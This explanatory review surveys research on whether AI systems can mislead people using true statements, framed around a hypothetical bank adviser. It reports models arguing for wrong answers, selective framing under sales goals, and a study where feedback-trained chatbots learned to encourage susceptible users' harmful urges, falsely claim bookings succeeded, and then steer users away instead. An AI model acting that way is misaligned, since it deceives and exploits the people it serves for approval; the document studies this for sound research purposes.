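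When arguing for wrong answers to the same questions, GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Both models made false statements in nearly all of these conversations. Earlier in the series, GPT-4.5 conceded in some conversations, nearly always when it was defending a wrong answer. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. If a bank relies on its adviser to back down when defending a bad product, a newer model may be less likely to do so.

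### Do people learn to distrust a misleading adviser?

The same experiments tested whether people stop listening to an adviser that keeps steering them wrong. In the third experiment, 203 students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5. On the first four, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with the others. On the fifth, it argued against the correct answer the student had been most confident about. About half the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

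| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much warier of the adviser that had been wrong. Without that feedback, an adviser's record made no reliable difference, and the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students. These students were fully misled, because they gave up a true belief for a false one.

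A message that stated the wrong answer and gave no reasons also persuaded 16% of the students who had received only wrong answers and no feedback. This supports the idea that some participants in the conspiracy experiments were deferring to the AI, whatever facts it gave them.

People were easier to mislead when they were less sure of themselves. Across all four experiments, when people were only 50% confident in their own view, an AI arguing for the right answer had almost no advantage over one arguing for the wrong answer. When they were 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 percentage points. People usually ask for advice about things they are unsure of, and the conspiracy experiments included only undecided people.

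Even students who discovered that their adviser was always wrong could not tell whether it had made honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. In the first experiment, they rated the two explanations about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). In the conspiracy experiments without a truth constraint, people rated the AI's arguments for the theory as stronger than its arguments against it.

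Margaret would get this feedback later than the students, who learned within minutes that the adviser's conclusion was wrong. If she looks up what the bank's adviser told her, she will find that every statement is correct and may trust it more as a result. She will learn that its conclusion was wrong only when the fund falls.

### Fixed facts and a sales goal

*JANUS*, the test that includes Margaret's fund, examines which choices a model changes when it uses true facts to promote something. Each scenario gives the model six facts about a product or policy, three favourable and three adverse. Giannouris and colleagues had 12 models or model versions each write a neutral summary and a goal-driven one for 160 scenarios. The table shows how the goal-driven summaries differed from the neutral ones, on average.

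| Choice | Effect of the goal |
|---|---|
| Including adverse facts | Fell from 99.6% to 98.5% |
| Including favourable facts | Fell from 99.3% to 98.9% |
| Putting a favourable fact before an adverse one | Rose by about 11 percentage points |
| Wording facts in a way that suits the goal (−1 to 1) | Rose by 0.20 |

The models kept nearly all of the facts but changed their order and framing. One summary described a health insurance plan's refusal to cover most care outside its network as an "emergency safety net". It also added that this restriction kept premiums low, which was not among the facts. The instructions for the goal-driven summaries did not explicitly forbid such additions, so this test was looser than one that strictly required the models to be truthful.

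Omission may be more common in practice. A model summarizing six listed facts can easily include them all, and leaving one out is conspicuous. But an adviser in a chat might have dozens of facts about a fund and mention only two or three.

*JANUS* had no human listeners other than the annotators who compared some of the summaries with the full evidence. The scores therefore describe the text, and showing whether these changes mislead anyone would require measuring what listeners believe.

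Giannouris and colleagues also went beyond asking for accuracy by telling two small models to cover all the facts and not to soften or amplify any of them. The models still had their sales goals, but the shift in framing shrank by almost two thirds. A bank could add an instruction like this to its ban on false statements.

Banning false statements would still be worthwhile on its own. In the conspiracy experiments, a single instruction to use only true facts prevented more than half of the false belief that the model would otherwise have created, and weakened its honest arguments only slightly. But the ban leaves the model free to choose the order, emphasis and wording of those facts.

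### What the speakers knew about their listeners

None of these studies varied how much the model knew about its listener, so their results cannot show whether that knowledge made the model more misleading. The models always had some information about the listener. In the conspiracy experiments, every conversation opened with the participant's own description of the theory. In the advice experiments, the AI could always see its earlier conversations with the same person. In *JANUS*, both versions of the instructions described the same recipient.

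Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and used machine learning to look for patterns in who was easiest to persuade. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and people who used it often were harder to persuade. Age, race, religiosity and political views, which a profile typically contains, made no reliable difference.

Knowing who is easy to persuade would help a speaker decide whom to approach, but not what to tell them. The researchers did not test which true statements worked on which people.

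## Has anyone tested listener knowledge and misleading speech together?

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether knowing the listener helps an AI mislead with true statements. Researchers would have to vary both what the speaker knows about the listener and whether the speaker must tell the truth, then measure how accurate the listener's beliefs are afterward. The closest experiments all leave out at least one of these steps.

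If an AI that is free to lie misleads more people when it has their profiles, it may just be choosing better lies. If every speaker can say only true things and has the same information, as in the conspiracy experiments, the results show how far true statements can mislead but not whether a profile helps. If the researchers measure only persuasion, they can't tell whether the AI misled anyone.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment that varied both personalization and the warmth of the AI's style. Participants decided whether to accept an expert's recommended budget for a fictional project. The researchers used opinions instead of factual claims to keep the AI's accuracy from affecting the results, so the experiment could not show whether anyone was misled.

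### A game in which the speaker cannot lie

The policy game described earlier comes closest, because a persuader wins by getting the target to choose a proposal that it would reject if it knew all the facts. In the original version, from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), persuaders could not report false information, so they could win only by choosing which true facts to share. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games when the researchers told it what the target knew and wanted. When it had to find this out for itself, it did not reliably beat chance.

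This is the clearest evidence that knowing the listener can help a speaker mislead with the truth. But the target was a program that never considered what the persuader had left out, and knowing the target was unusually useful in this game because persuaders lost if they revealed too much.

Information about the target helped only models that could plan with it. GPT-4o and two Llama models won no more than 20% of games even when they had this information. o1-preview mainly struggled to ask for it. When the researchers made o1-preview choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of 20 games without being told anything about the target. Hinting that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not improve its results. A bank could get a similar benefit by having its adviser go through a questionnaire with each customer before recommending anything.

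In the later experiments with human targets, o3 made up details. The game's materials stated only whether each proposal would increase, decrease or not affect things such as ocean energy and the health of marine ecosystems. But in the sample conversations that Moore and colleagues published, o3 told one person that 2% of a project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral, and told another that the turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%. o3's advantage from knowing people's values may therefore have come partly from making up more persuasive details.

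No version of the game compared persuaders who could lie with persuaders who could not, and none measured belief accuracy.

### Profiles and invented statistics

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, combined personalization with fabrication. They had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini on topics such as whether to limit space tourism. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, argued for their side over three rounds, and then rated their agreement again. Each person took part in four kinds of debate and read two fixed arguments, one by a human and one by the AI, for a total of 198 interactions.

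In some debates, the AI received the person's age, gender, profession, education, country and personality scores. In some, its instructions encouraged it to cite statistics and allowed it to make them up, and it invented nearly all the ones it cited. The table shows the average shift toward the AI's side, in points on the seven-point scale. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.46 points.

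| | No instruction about statistics | Invented statistics allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal details** | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| **Personal details** | 0.48 | 1.15 |

Personal details seem to have made the AI less persuasive when it argued normally and more persuasive when it could invent statistics. The two effects differ by 0.63 points, but the margin of error is about 0.9 points if we treat the four averages as independent, so the true difference could easily be zero.

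The debates with both features also differed in having three copies of the model confer before each reply. One suggested how to approach the person, another supplied statistics, and a third wrote the response. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that this planning might explain the improvement. In their headline comparison, the combined version moved 51% of people in the intended direction, compared with 32% for the fixed arguments by humans. That gap is even harder to interpret because the two differed in almost every respect.

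Personal details could plausibly help a speaker who makes things up. In one debate about social media, the first copy noted that the participant was a teacher who valued individual expression and might fear censorship. The second then supplied a survey in which 62% of users said that moderation leads to healthier discussion. Without personal details, the AI sometimes chose poor arguments, as when it tried to persuade a supporter of climate disclosure rules by citing what the rules would cost companies.

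An AI that can invent statistics can make one up to suit any listener, while an AI limited to true statements needs a suitable fact to exist. *Tailored Truths* had no group in which the AI could use only genuine statistics, and it measured opinions on questions with no agreed answer. Its results are therefore about personalized fabrication and provide little evidence about misleading people with true statements.

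### Models trained on users' approval

An AI can also learn to treat listeners differently without anyone telling it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn positive ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one set of conversations, the users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as wanting to take drugs or steal. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but a few susceptible users gave them when the chatbot encouraged the urges.

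Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using the users' background descriptions, which portrayed susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The result held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. The model learned to treat the groups differently because doing so earned the best ratings from both.

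Ordinary tests would have missed this behavior. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A test can't reveal the behavior unless it includes the kind of user who triggers it.

Openly encouraging someone to take drugs is not paltering, but two of the other simulations come closer. In one, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the bad consequences. In the other, a booking system failed and users gave poor ratings if the chatbot admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to discourage users from taking the trip.

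Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. A rule against lying might similarly push the bank's adviser toward subtler methods. However, the simulations that showed targeting of susceptible users were different from those that showed the switch from lying to steering, so the study gives no evidence that the model steered some users more skilfully because it knew more about them.

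Later work examined what happens when a model can't see what each user wants. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were to blame in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in half of these posts.

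When the users' wishes were hidden during training, the model became more likely to reassure everyone. For each ten-point increase in the percentage of training users who wanted reassurance, the share of at-fault posters it reassured rose by three to four points. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong hardly helped at-fault posters. Reassurance rose by 11 points among those who asked and by 13 among those who didn't.

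When the users' wishes were stated during training, the model mostly targeted those who wanted reassurance, as Williams and colleagues had found. It reassured at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault. It reassured other at-fault users less often than before training, so knowing what people wanted changed who received false reassurance, and some people got more honest answers.

Zhang and colleagues varied what the model knew about its listeners and compared its replies with an outside verdict, which few other studies do. But they scored only the replies and did not measure anyone's beliefs. Telling someone they did nothing wrong is also different from misleading them with carefully chosen facts. Neither research team used real people as listeners during training.

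*Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents* (Starace and Soule, 2026) reports simulations in which AI agents played a text adventure. The agents met their goals in 32.0% of games when a deceptive speaker knew their values and motives, compared with 39.3% of games with no speaker. In 88.5% of its replies, the speaker used true statements with misleading emphasis. The harm was concentrated in agents whose motive was to explore. Because the comparison games had no speaker, the results cannot show that knowing the target caused the harm.

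### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to four groups. In each, an AI would try to convince them of something false. The invented numbers in this table show how far people's beliefs might be from the truth afterward, on a 0 to 100 scale.

| | No profile | Profile | Added error from the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI may lie** | 50 | 51 | 1 |
| **AI has a truth constraint** | 40 | 43 | 3 |

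The bottom row tests the main claim. If people ended up further from the truth when a truthful AI had their profiles, then knowing the listener helped it mislead them with true statements. The difference between the rows, two points in this example, is called the interaction. It shows whether a profile helps a speaker who can't lie more than one who can. In theory, it could help either one more.

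The missing experiment needs questions with known answers, like those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* That study also limited the AI's messages to 300 characters. A similar limit would suit the missing experiment, because a profile of the listener should matter more when the AI's messages are short.

Several other choices would affect what the results mean:

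- **What the profile contains.** It should include what the person already believes about the question, and why, not just details such as age and party.
- **How much the AI can learn anyway.** Sending a single message would keep people from telling the AI what is in their profiles.
- **How to enforce the truth constraint.** An instruction to be accurate is not enough. Researchers could give the AI a list of checked facts and let it choose their order and emphasis, then check the final wording. Discarding messages with false claims afterward would not work as well, because the remaining groups might no longer be comparable.
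- **What the AI does without a profile.** It should send the most misleading generic message that the researchers can find. A profile could otherwise look useful only because the generic message was poor.

Another group could receive messages the AI wrote using someone else's profile. If those messages misled people just as well, the AI would not be benefiting from accurate knowledge of the listener. The researchers could also ask participants what they took each statement to suggest, which nobody did in the conspiracy experiments.

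Researchers would need to tell participants the truth at the end. Timm and colleagues told people about the invented statistics as soon as the debates ended, so they could not test whether the effects lasted. If the AI had paltered, researchers would also have to explain what it left out.

### How many people it would take

The experiment would have to be large, because the effect could be small. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information added less than one point to persuasion. Its effect on how badly people are misled could be larger or smaller. Even the evidence on persuasion is "conflicting", according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). One point would still matter under a truth constraint, because the whole rise in belief in conspiracy theories under that constraint was only about 4.6 points.

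Suppose people's final errors have a standard deviation of 25 points, which means that they vary widely from person to person. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point difference between two groups (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction if there is none. The number of people in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² = 9,800

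The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula has a 2 because both groups' averages are uncertain. An interaction compares four uncertain averages, so the 2 becomes a 4. Detecting a one-point interaction therefore requires 19,600 people in each of the four groups. The total is 78,400 people, slightly more than the 76,977 participations in all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments in *Science*.

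Measuring people's beliefs before the message can greatly reduce the required sample sizes. If one person moves from 78 to 80 and another from 29 to 30, most of the gap between their final answers was there before the AI wrote anything. Researchers who adjust for starting beliefs need to detect the AI's effect only against the variation that remains. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's errors before and after the message.

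| Correlation between first and final errors | People per group for a one-point difference | People per group for a one-point interaction | Total for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first measurement | 9,800 | 19,600 | 78,400 |
| 0.5 | 7,350 | 14,700 | 58,800 |
| 0.7 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,860 | 3,720 | 14,900 |

Subtracting each person's first error from their final one is less efficient. At a correlation of 0.7, it multiplies the required sample by 0.6 instead of 0.51. At 0.5 it doesn't reduce the sample, and below that it requires more people than ignoring the first measurement.

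Looking for a larger effect reduces the required sample even more, because the sample shrinks with the square of the effect. Detecting a three-point interaction takes a ninth as many people as detecting a one-point interaction, or about 4,400 in total with a correlation of 0.7. Researchers could make a large effect more likely by first testing facts on a separate sample, then choosing questions on which different facts mislead different people. The result would apply only to questions of that kind, but if a profile made no difference even there, it would be unlikely to matter much elsewhere.

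Researchers can also test the main claim without the interaction, by dropping the two groups in which the AI may lie and comparing only truthful AIs with and without profiles. At a correlation of 0.7, detecting a one-point difference would then take about 10,000 people instead of 40,000.

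## Do the laboratory effects appear in everyday use?

AI persuasion seems to have much smaller effects outside the laboratory, at least in politics. In the most direct test so far, a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views for eight weeks moved them about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. Someone who asks an adviser about a fund may be easier to influence because they raised the subject themselves, but the experiment did not cover purchases.

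### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment whose plan was registered in advance. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, and everyone had a chatbot to use for eight weeks. The table shows how far attitudes toward one economic policy moved, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes vary) and in percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

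| Group | Shift in attitudes | Shift on the yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that argued against the user's view whenever the policy came up | 0.034 | 1 point |
| Ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |
| Ordinary chatbot only | Comparison group | Comparison group |

If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the smaller effect would be between 0.06 and 0.09, depending on how well people's starting attitudes predicted their final ones. The hidden arguments may therefore have had no effect, or an effect about three times as large as the one measured, which would still be far below 0.36.

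Kalla's explanation is that researchers assign people to openly persuasive conversations, which a chatbot can't force on anyone in everyday use. Survey experiments therefore probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies.

The hidden chatbot argued only when the policy came up naturally, so its average effect depends on how often that happened. Suppose only 9% of its users mentioned the policy, and the chatbot moved each of them as far as the open conversation would have. The average effect across the whole group would then be about 0.03, close to what Kalla found. In that case, the chatbot would be as persuasive as it is in the laboratory whenever the policy came up, and its influence would grow if people asked it about politics more often. If every user had mentioned the policy, the same average would mean that hidden arguments were only a tenth as strong as open ones,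 which would be much less worrying.

Timing could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to account for a tenfold difference. The open conversation came last, while the effect of a hidden argument from the second week had more than a month to fade. However, in an earlier experiment on immigration policy that Kalla also worked on, a single chatbot conversation kept 57% of its effect after five weeks.

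The result suggests that small, unnoticed arguments don't always add up to a large change. But the study covered only one policy and one custom-built chatbot, and it measured persuasion, not whether the chatbot misled anyone.

Purchases and health decisions could also turn out differently. Margaret opens the chat by asking where to put her savings, so the bank's adviser doesn't have to wait for a chance to mention its fund. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI characters that promote sustainable habits, cites research in which conversational AI steered consumers' choices and the consumers did not reliably notice. In the research it cites, people also seldom detected manipulative turns in a conversation, but a warning at the right moment made them less likely to comply.

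### Personalized ads in real delivery

Advertisers can already send AI-written messages to people who never agreed to join an experiment. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, using ads for a *Guardian* travel article on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. Separate campaigns targeted women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. Each campaign compared five ads for three days, with a daily budget of €20 per ad.

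One ad was a picture without text, and one had generic text. For the other three, a language model personalized the text for the group by matching its tone, adding themes that might appeal to it, or stressing parts of the article that might appeal to it. Stressing parts of the article is closest to what the bank's adviser does, because the writer only selects among facts that are already there. For example, a model might stress endurance to men and scenery to women when advertising an article about hiking.

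The table shows the share of people reached who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with each ad.

| Group | No text | Generic text | Matched tone | Added themes | Selected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55+ | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

Personalization brought no reliable overall gain. Matching the tone seemed to help with women and young adults, but the picture alone did almost as well with both groups, so the generic text they saw may just have been weak. A matched tone reduced engagement among older adults. Each ad reached about 480 to 820 people, so differences of four or five points could easily be due to chance.

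Meta's own targeting makes these results harder to interpret. Its testing tool gave each ad a separate audience, but the delivery system then selected recipients within that audience, favouring those it predicted would respond. El Fraihi and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences to the text alone. This targeting might also hide a benefit of personalization. If the system already delivers a generic ad to people who like it, the advertiser gains less from rewriting it.

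The text also affected which people the system showed the ad to. In a second experiment, the researchers set no limits on age or gender. Men made up 63% of the audience for the picture alone, but 54% when the ad included text in a tone meant for women. Selecting facts for young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%. A tone meant for older adults instead cut their share from 14% to 8%. If the bank wrote an ad for retirees like Margaret, the ad might similarly reach fewer of them.

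People's stated preferences were a poor guide to how the ads performed on Meta. In a survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults most often picked the generic ad as the most appealing, yet it had no advantage with these groups in the Meta campaigns. Neither the survey nor the campaigns measured whether the ads changed anyone's beliefs, and the researchers had removed misleading ads beforehand.

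### What a persuaded voter costs

Researchers pay people to take part in survey experiments, but political campaigns have to attract their audience. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated how much persuasion costs when a campaign must also pay to reach people. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

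The researchers then bought small numbers of real conversations in three ways. They ran ads on Meta that invited people to talk to a chatbot, ran similar ads that offered $1 to do so, and worked out the price of recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. For traditional campaigning, they used the price of unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
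|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through ads | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

According to Hedrih (2026) in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the published version of the paper puts the cost of using chatbots at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here means one additional person who supports the policy, which is not the same as a changed vote.

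The assumptions strongly favour the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to a real YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect, although they noticed that people who arrived through Meta were less willing to engage with it than survey participants were. With the experts' median, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7, so the chatbot may well not be cheaper.

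Chen and colleagues also conclude that traditional methods are easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a chatbot that spoke to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing that ad to 130 million adults would persuade an estimated 57,000, which may be too high because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000 under the 1% assumption, or about 290,000 under the experts' median, so the case for traditional methods is much stronger if the 1% figure is too pessimistic.

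Better models would lower the cost of each persuaded voter but would not make people start a conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer systems on the same immigration policy. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. In the earlier estimates, running the chatbot cost only about five cents per conversation, and almost all of the money went on finding someone to talk to.

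### The dispute over missing effects

Campaigns tried AI persuasion in the November 2026 US midterm elections. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia, used chatbots to text with voters. Chatbots like these work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds.

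Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory effects don't show up in the world. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations have done badly too. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on those using its models scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

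The reply rate is the most convincing of these points, because it measures the step that survey experiments skip. The polling argument is weaker, because an ad with AI-generated pictures is very different from a conversation, and if the ads changed minds early, the polls would already have included the change. Many other things also influence an election. The report on influence operations is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

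Simon (2026) takes a milder position in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He accepts that AI can persuade people but thinks that getting their attention is difficult and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. AI can also influence what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour in experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, though the participants in both cases had already agreed to talk.

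Other researchers suggest that real influence could go unnoticed. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that a persuasion attempt that seems to fail may still leave someone in doubt, and may affect vulnerable people the test did not include. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that small nudges, including selective presentation of facts, can add up to considerable influence. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that if people come to rely on AI for political information, whoever gained control of such a system would already have their attention.

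Known cases don't settle whether the laboratory effects appear in everyday use. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of state-linked actors using it to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. It adds that these examples don't show how effective the influence is.

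Kalla's experiment counts against the strongest version of the worry, because it found very little influence even though random assignment can detect influence that users don't notice. Elections are a poor place to look for an effect this small. If every chatbot had shifted its users by the one point that Kalla measured, nobody could have seen it in results that the polls missed by four points.

Tadepalli's argument and the worry about hidden influence are both consistent with seeing no public effect, but they imply different results when people raise a subject with a chatbot themselves. If AI persuades people in experiments mainly because the experiments recruit willing participants with weakly held opinions, as Tadepalli suggests, a biased assistant should have little effect on ordinary users, even when they ask about the subject. If private influence is strong but invisible, the assistant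 should have a clear effect on those users.

Kalla's design allows a first test. Among people who raised the policy without prompting, researchers could compare those who had the biased chatbot with those who had the ordinary one. The two groups should be alike if researchers select them by what they wrote before the chatbot first argued its case.

A stronger test would use a service that people already turn to for advice. The bank could randomly assign customers who ask about the fund to one of three versions of its adviser. One would give a balanced account, another would stress the same favourable facts to everybody, and a third would choose favourable facts to suit each customer. The bank would then record who bought the fund and ask what they believed about its risks and fees. If customers of the second version bought more and understood less than those who got the balanced account,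 the adviser would have influenced them in private, where no outsider could have seen it. Any further loss of understanding among customers of the third version would show the added effect of knowing the listener. A bank could hardly justify misleading customers for research, but companies often introduce changes to some users before others, and comparing those groups could answer much the same question.

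## What changes when one system speaks to millions of people?

When one system advises millions of people, a small average effect adds up to a large total, and errors that would cancel out among separate advisers push people in the same direction. Researchers have measured parts of both effects. There is weaker evidence that the danger grows when the system speaks to people privately or learns from their reactions. A candidate who privately tells different truths to different voters can win an election that no public statement could win, but researchers have shown this only in a mathematical model. A system that learns from people's reactions may learn to mislead them without anyone intending it, but researchers have seen this only in simulations.

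### What one point adds up to

A human adviser who sees ten customers a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years has 100,000 conversations. Advising 100 million people would take 1,000 such careers. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Suppose an assistant with 100 million users raises their average opinion of a fund by one point on a 0 to 100 scale. Everyone might have moved by one point, or 10 million people by ten points, or a million people from 0 to 100. These cases have different consequences even though the average change is the same.

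If the assistant raises everyone's opinion of the fund by one point, the number of decisions it changes depends on how many people were already close to buying. Say people buy the fund once their opinion of it passes 50. If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, 1% of users are within a point of buying, and the assistant creates a million new buyers. If most people have firm views and only 0.2% are that close, it creates 200,000.

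The one-point shift in the eight-week experiment was an average over everyone who had the biased chatbot, whether or not they mentioned the policy. Applied to 100 million users, it comes to a million changed answers. Only a tenth of users discuss politics with a chatbot, but the average already includes the other nine tenths, so the estimate should not be reduced to 100,000.

Laboratory results do need that reduction, because the average effect of 8.5 points in the *Science* experiments comes from people who all had a persuasive conversation. If a tenth of users had one, the average effect over all users would be 0.85 points.

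An assistant's total effect on beliefs is its average effect per user multiplied by the number of users. The average effect is unknown, because nobody has measured how far a widely used assistant moves its users' beliefs away from the truth.

### True headlines on Facebook

The best-measured case of accurate but misleading content at this scale involves news stories, not chatbots. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied links about COVID-19 vaccines that circulated widely on Facebook in the United States from January to March 2021. They asked whether outright falsehoods had done more to discourage vaccination than stories that fact-checkers had not flagged.

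MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study in which researchers showed thousands of survey participants randomly selected headlines from 130 stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. The researchers used this pattern to predict the effect of all 13,206 links in their data, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

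The table shows the results, some of them from CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report by an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

| | Stories flagged as false | Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect on a person who saw one | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated fall in vaccination intentions, averaged over 233 million users | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |

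The 46-fold difference comes almost entirely from reach. False claims lowered intentions by about 1.5 points in the survey experiments, but the flagged stories received only one view for every 27 users. Dividing 1.5 by 27 gives about 0.06 points per user, close to the researchers' estimate.

One story from the *Chicago Tribune* received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. Its headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the authorities were investigating the cause. Every word was true, and the article itself said that the cause of death was uncertain. But readers expect a headline to mention only what is relevant, so mentioning the vaccine implies that it killed him. A death soon after vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it. If about 1% of a population dies each year, almost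 400 of every million people vaccinated on the same day would die within two weeks even if the vaccine were harmless.

A fall of 2.28 percentage points across 233 million people would mean about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-skeptical content.

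These totals are based on the assumptions that a headline has the same effect on someone scrolling through Facebook as on a survey participant, and that the effects of several headlines add up. If the survey effects were ten times too large, the fall would be 0.23 points instead of 2.28. The 46-fold ratio is more reliable, because it would not change if the effects of flagged and unflagged stories were exaggerated by the same factor.

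The study measured persuasion by people's intentions, not by the accuracy of their beliefs about the vaccine. Unflagged content may also be inaccurate, since fact-checkers can't examine everything. In a talk about the study, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen (2025) calls the content that deserves more scrutiny "factually accurate but potentially misleading".

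The *Tribune* wrote one headline for everybody. It was a generic message, in the terms of the bank example, and it did harm without any listener model. If a single true sentence can reach 50 million people and suggest the same false conclusion to many of them, a system with an audience that large may have little need for profiles.

### Errors that don't cancel

Suppose N human advisers each rate how well a fund suits a typical customer. Some are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, with errors that average out to zero in the long run. Write s² for the variance of one adviser's error, which measures how large the errors typically are. If the advisers err independently, the variance of the sum of their errors is N × s². The average is the sum divided by N, which divides the variance by N², so

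variance of the average error = s²/N

If a typical error is 10 points and there are 100 advisers, the average of their ratings is typically off by one point. When one system advises everybody, all customers get the same error, so the variance stays at s² and the average is typically off by 10 points.

Each customer is no worse off, because a human adviser would also have been off by 10 points. But having one adviser instead of many changes outcomes that depend on everyone's combined choices, such as the price of the fund or the result of an election. With 100 advisers, the customers who buy too much roughly balance those who buy too little, whereas with one adviser they all buy too much or all buy too little.

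Real advisers usually fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, then N of them are worth only this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

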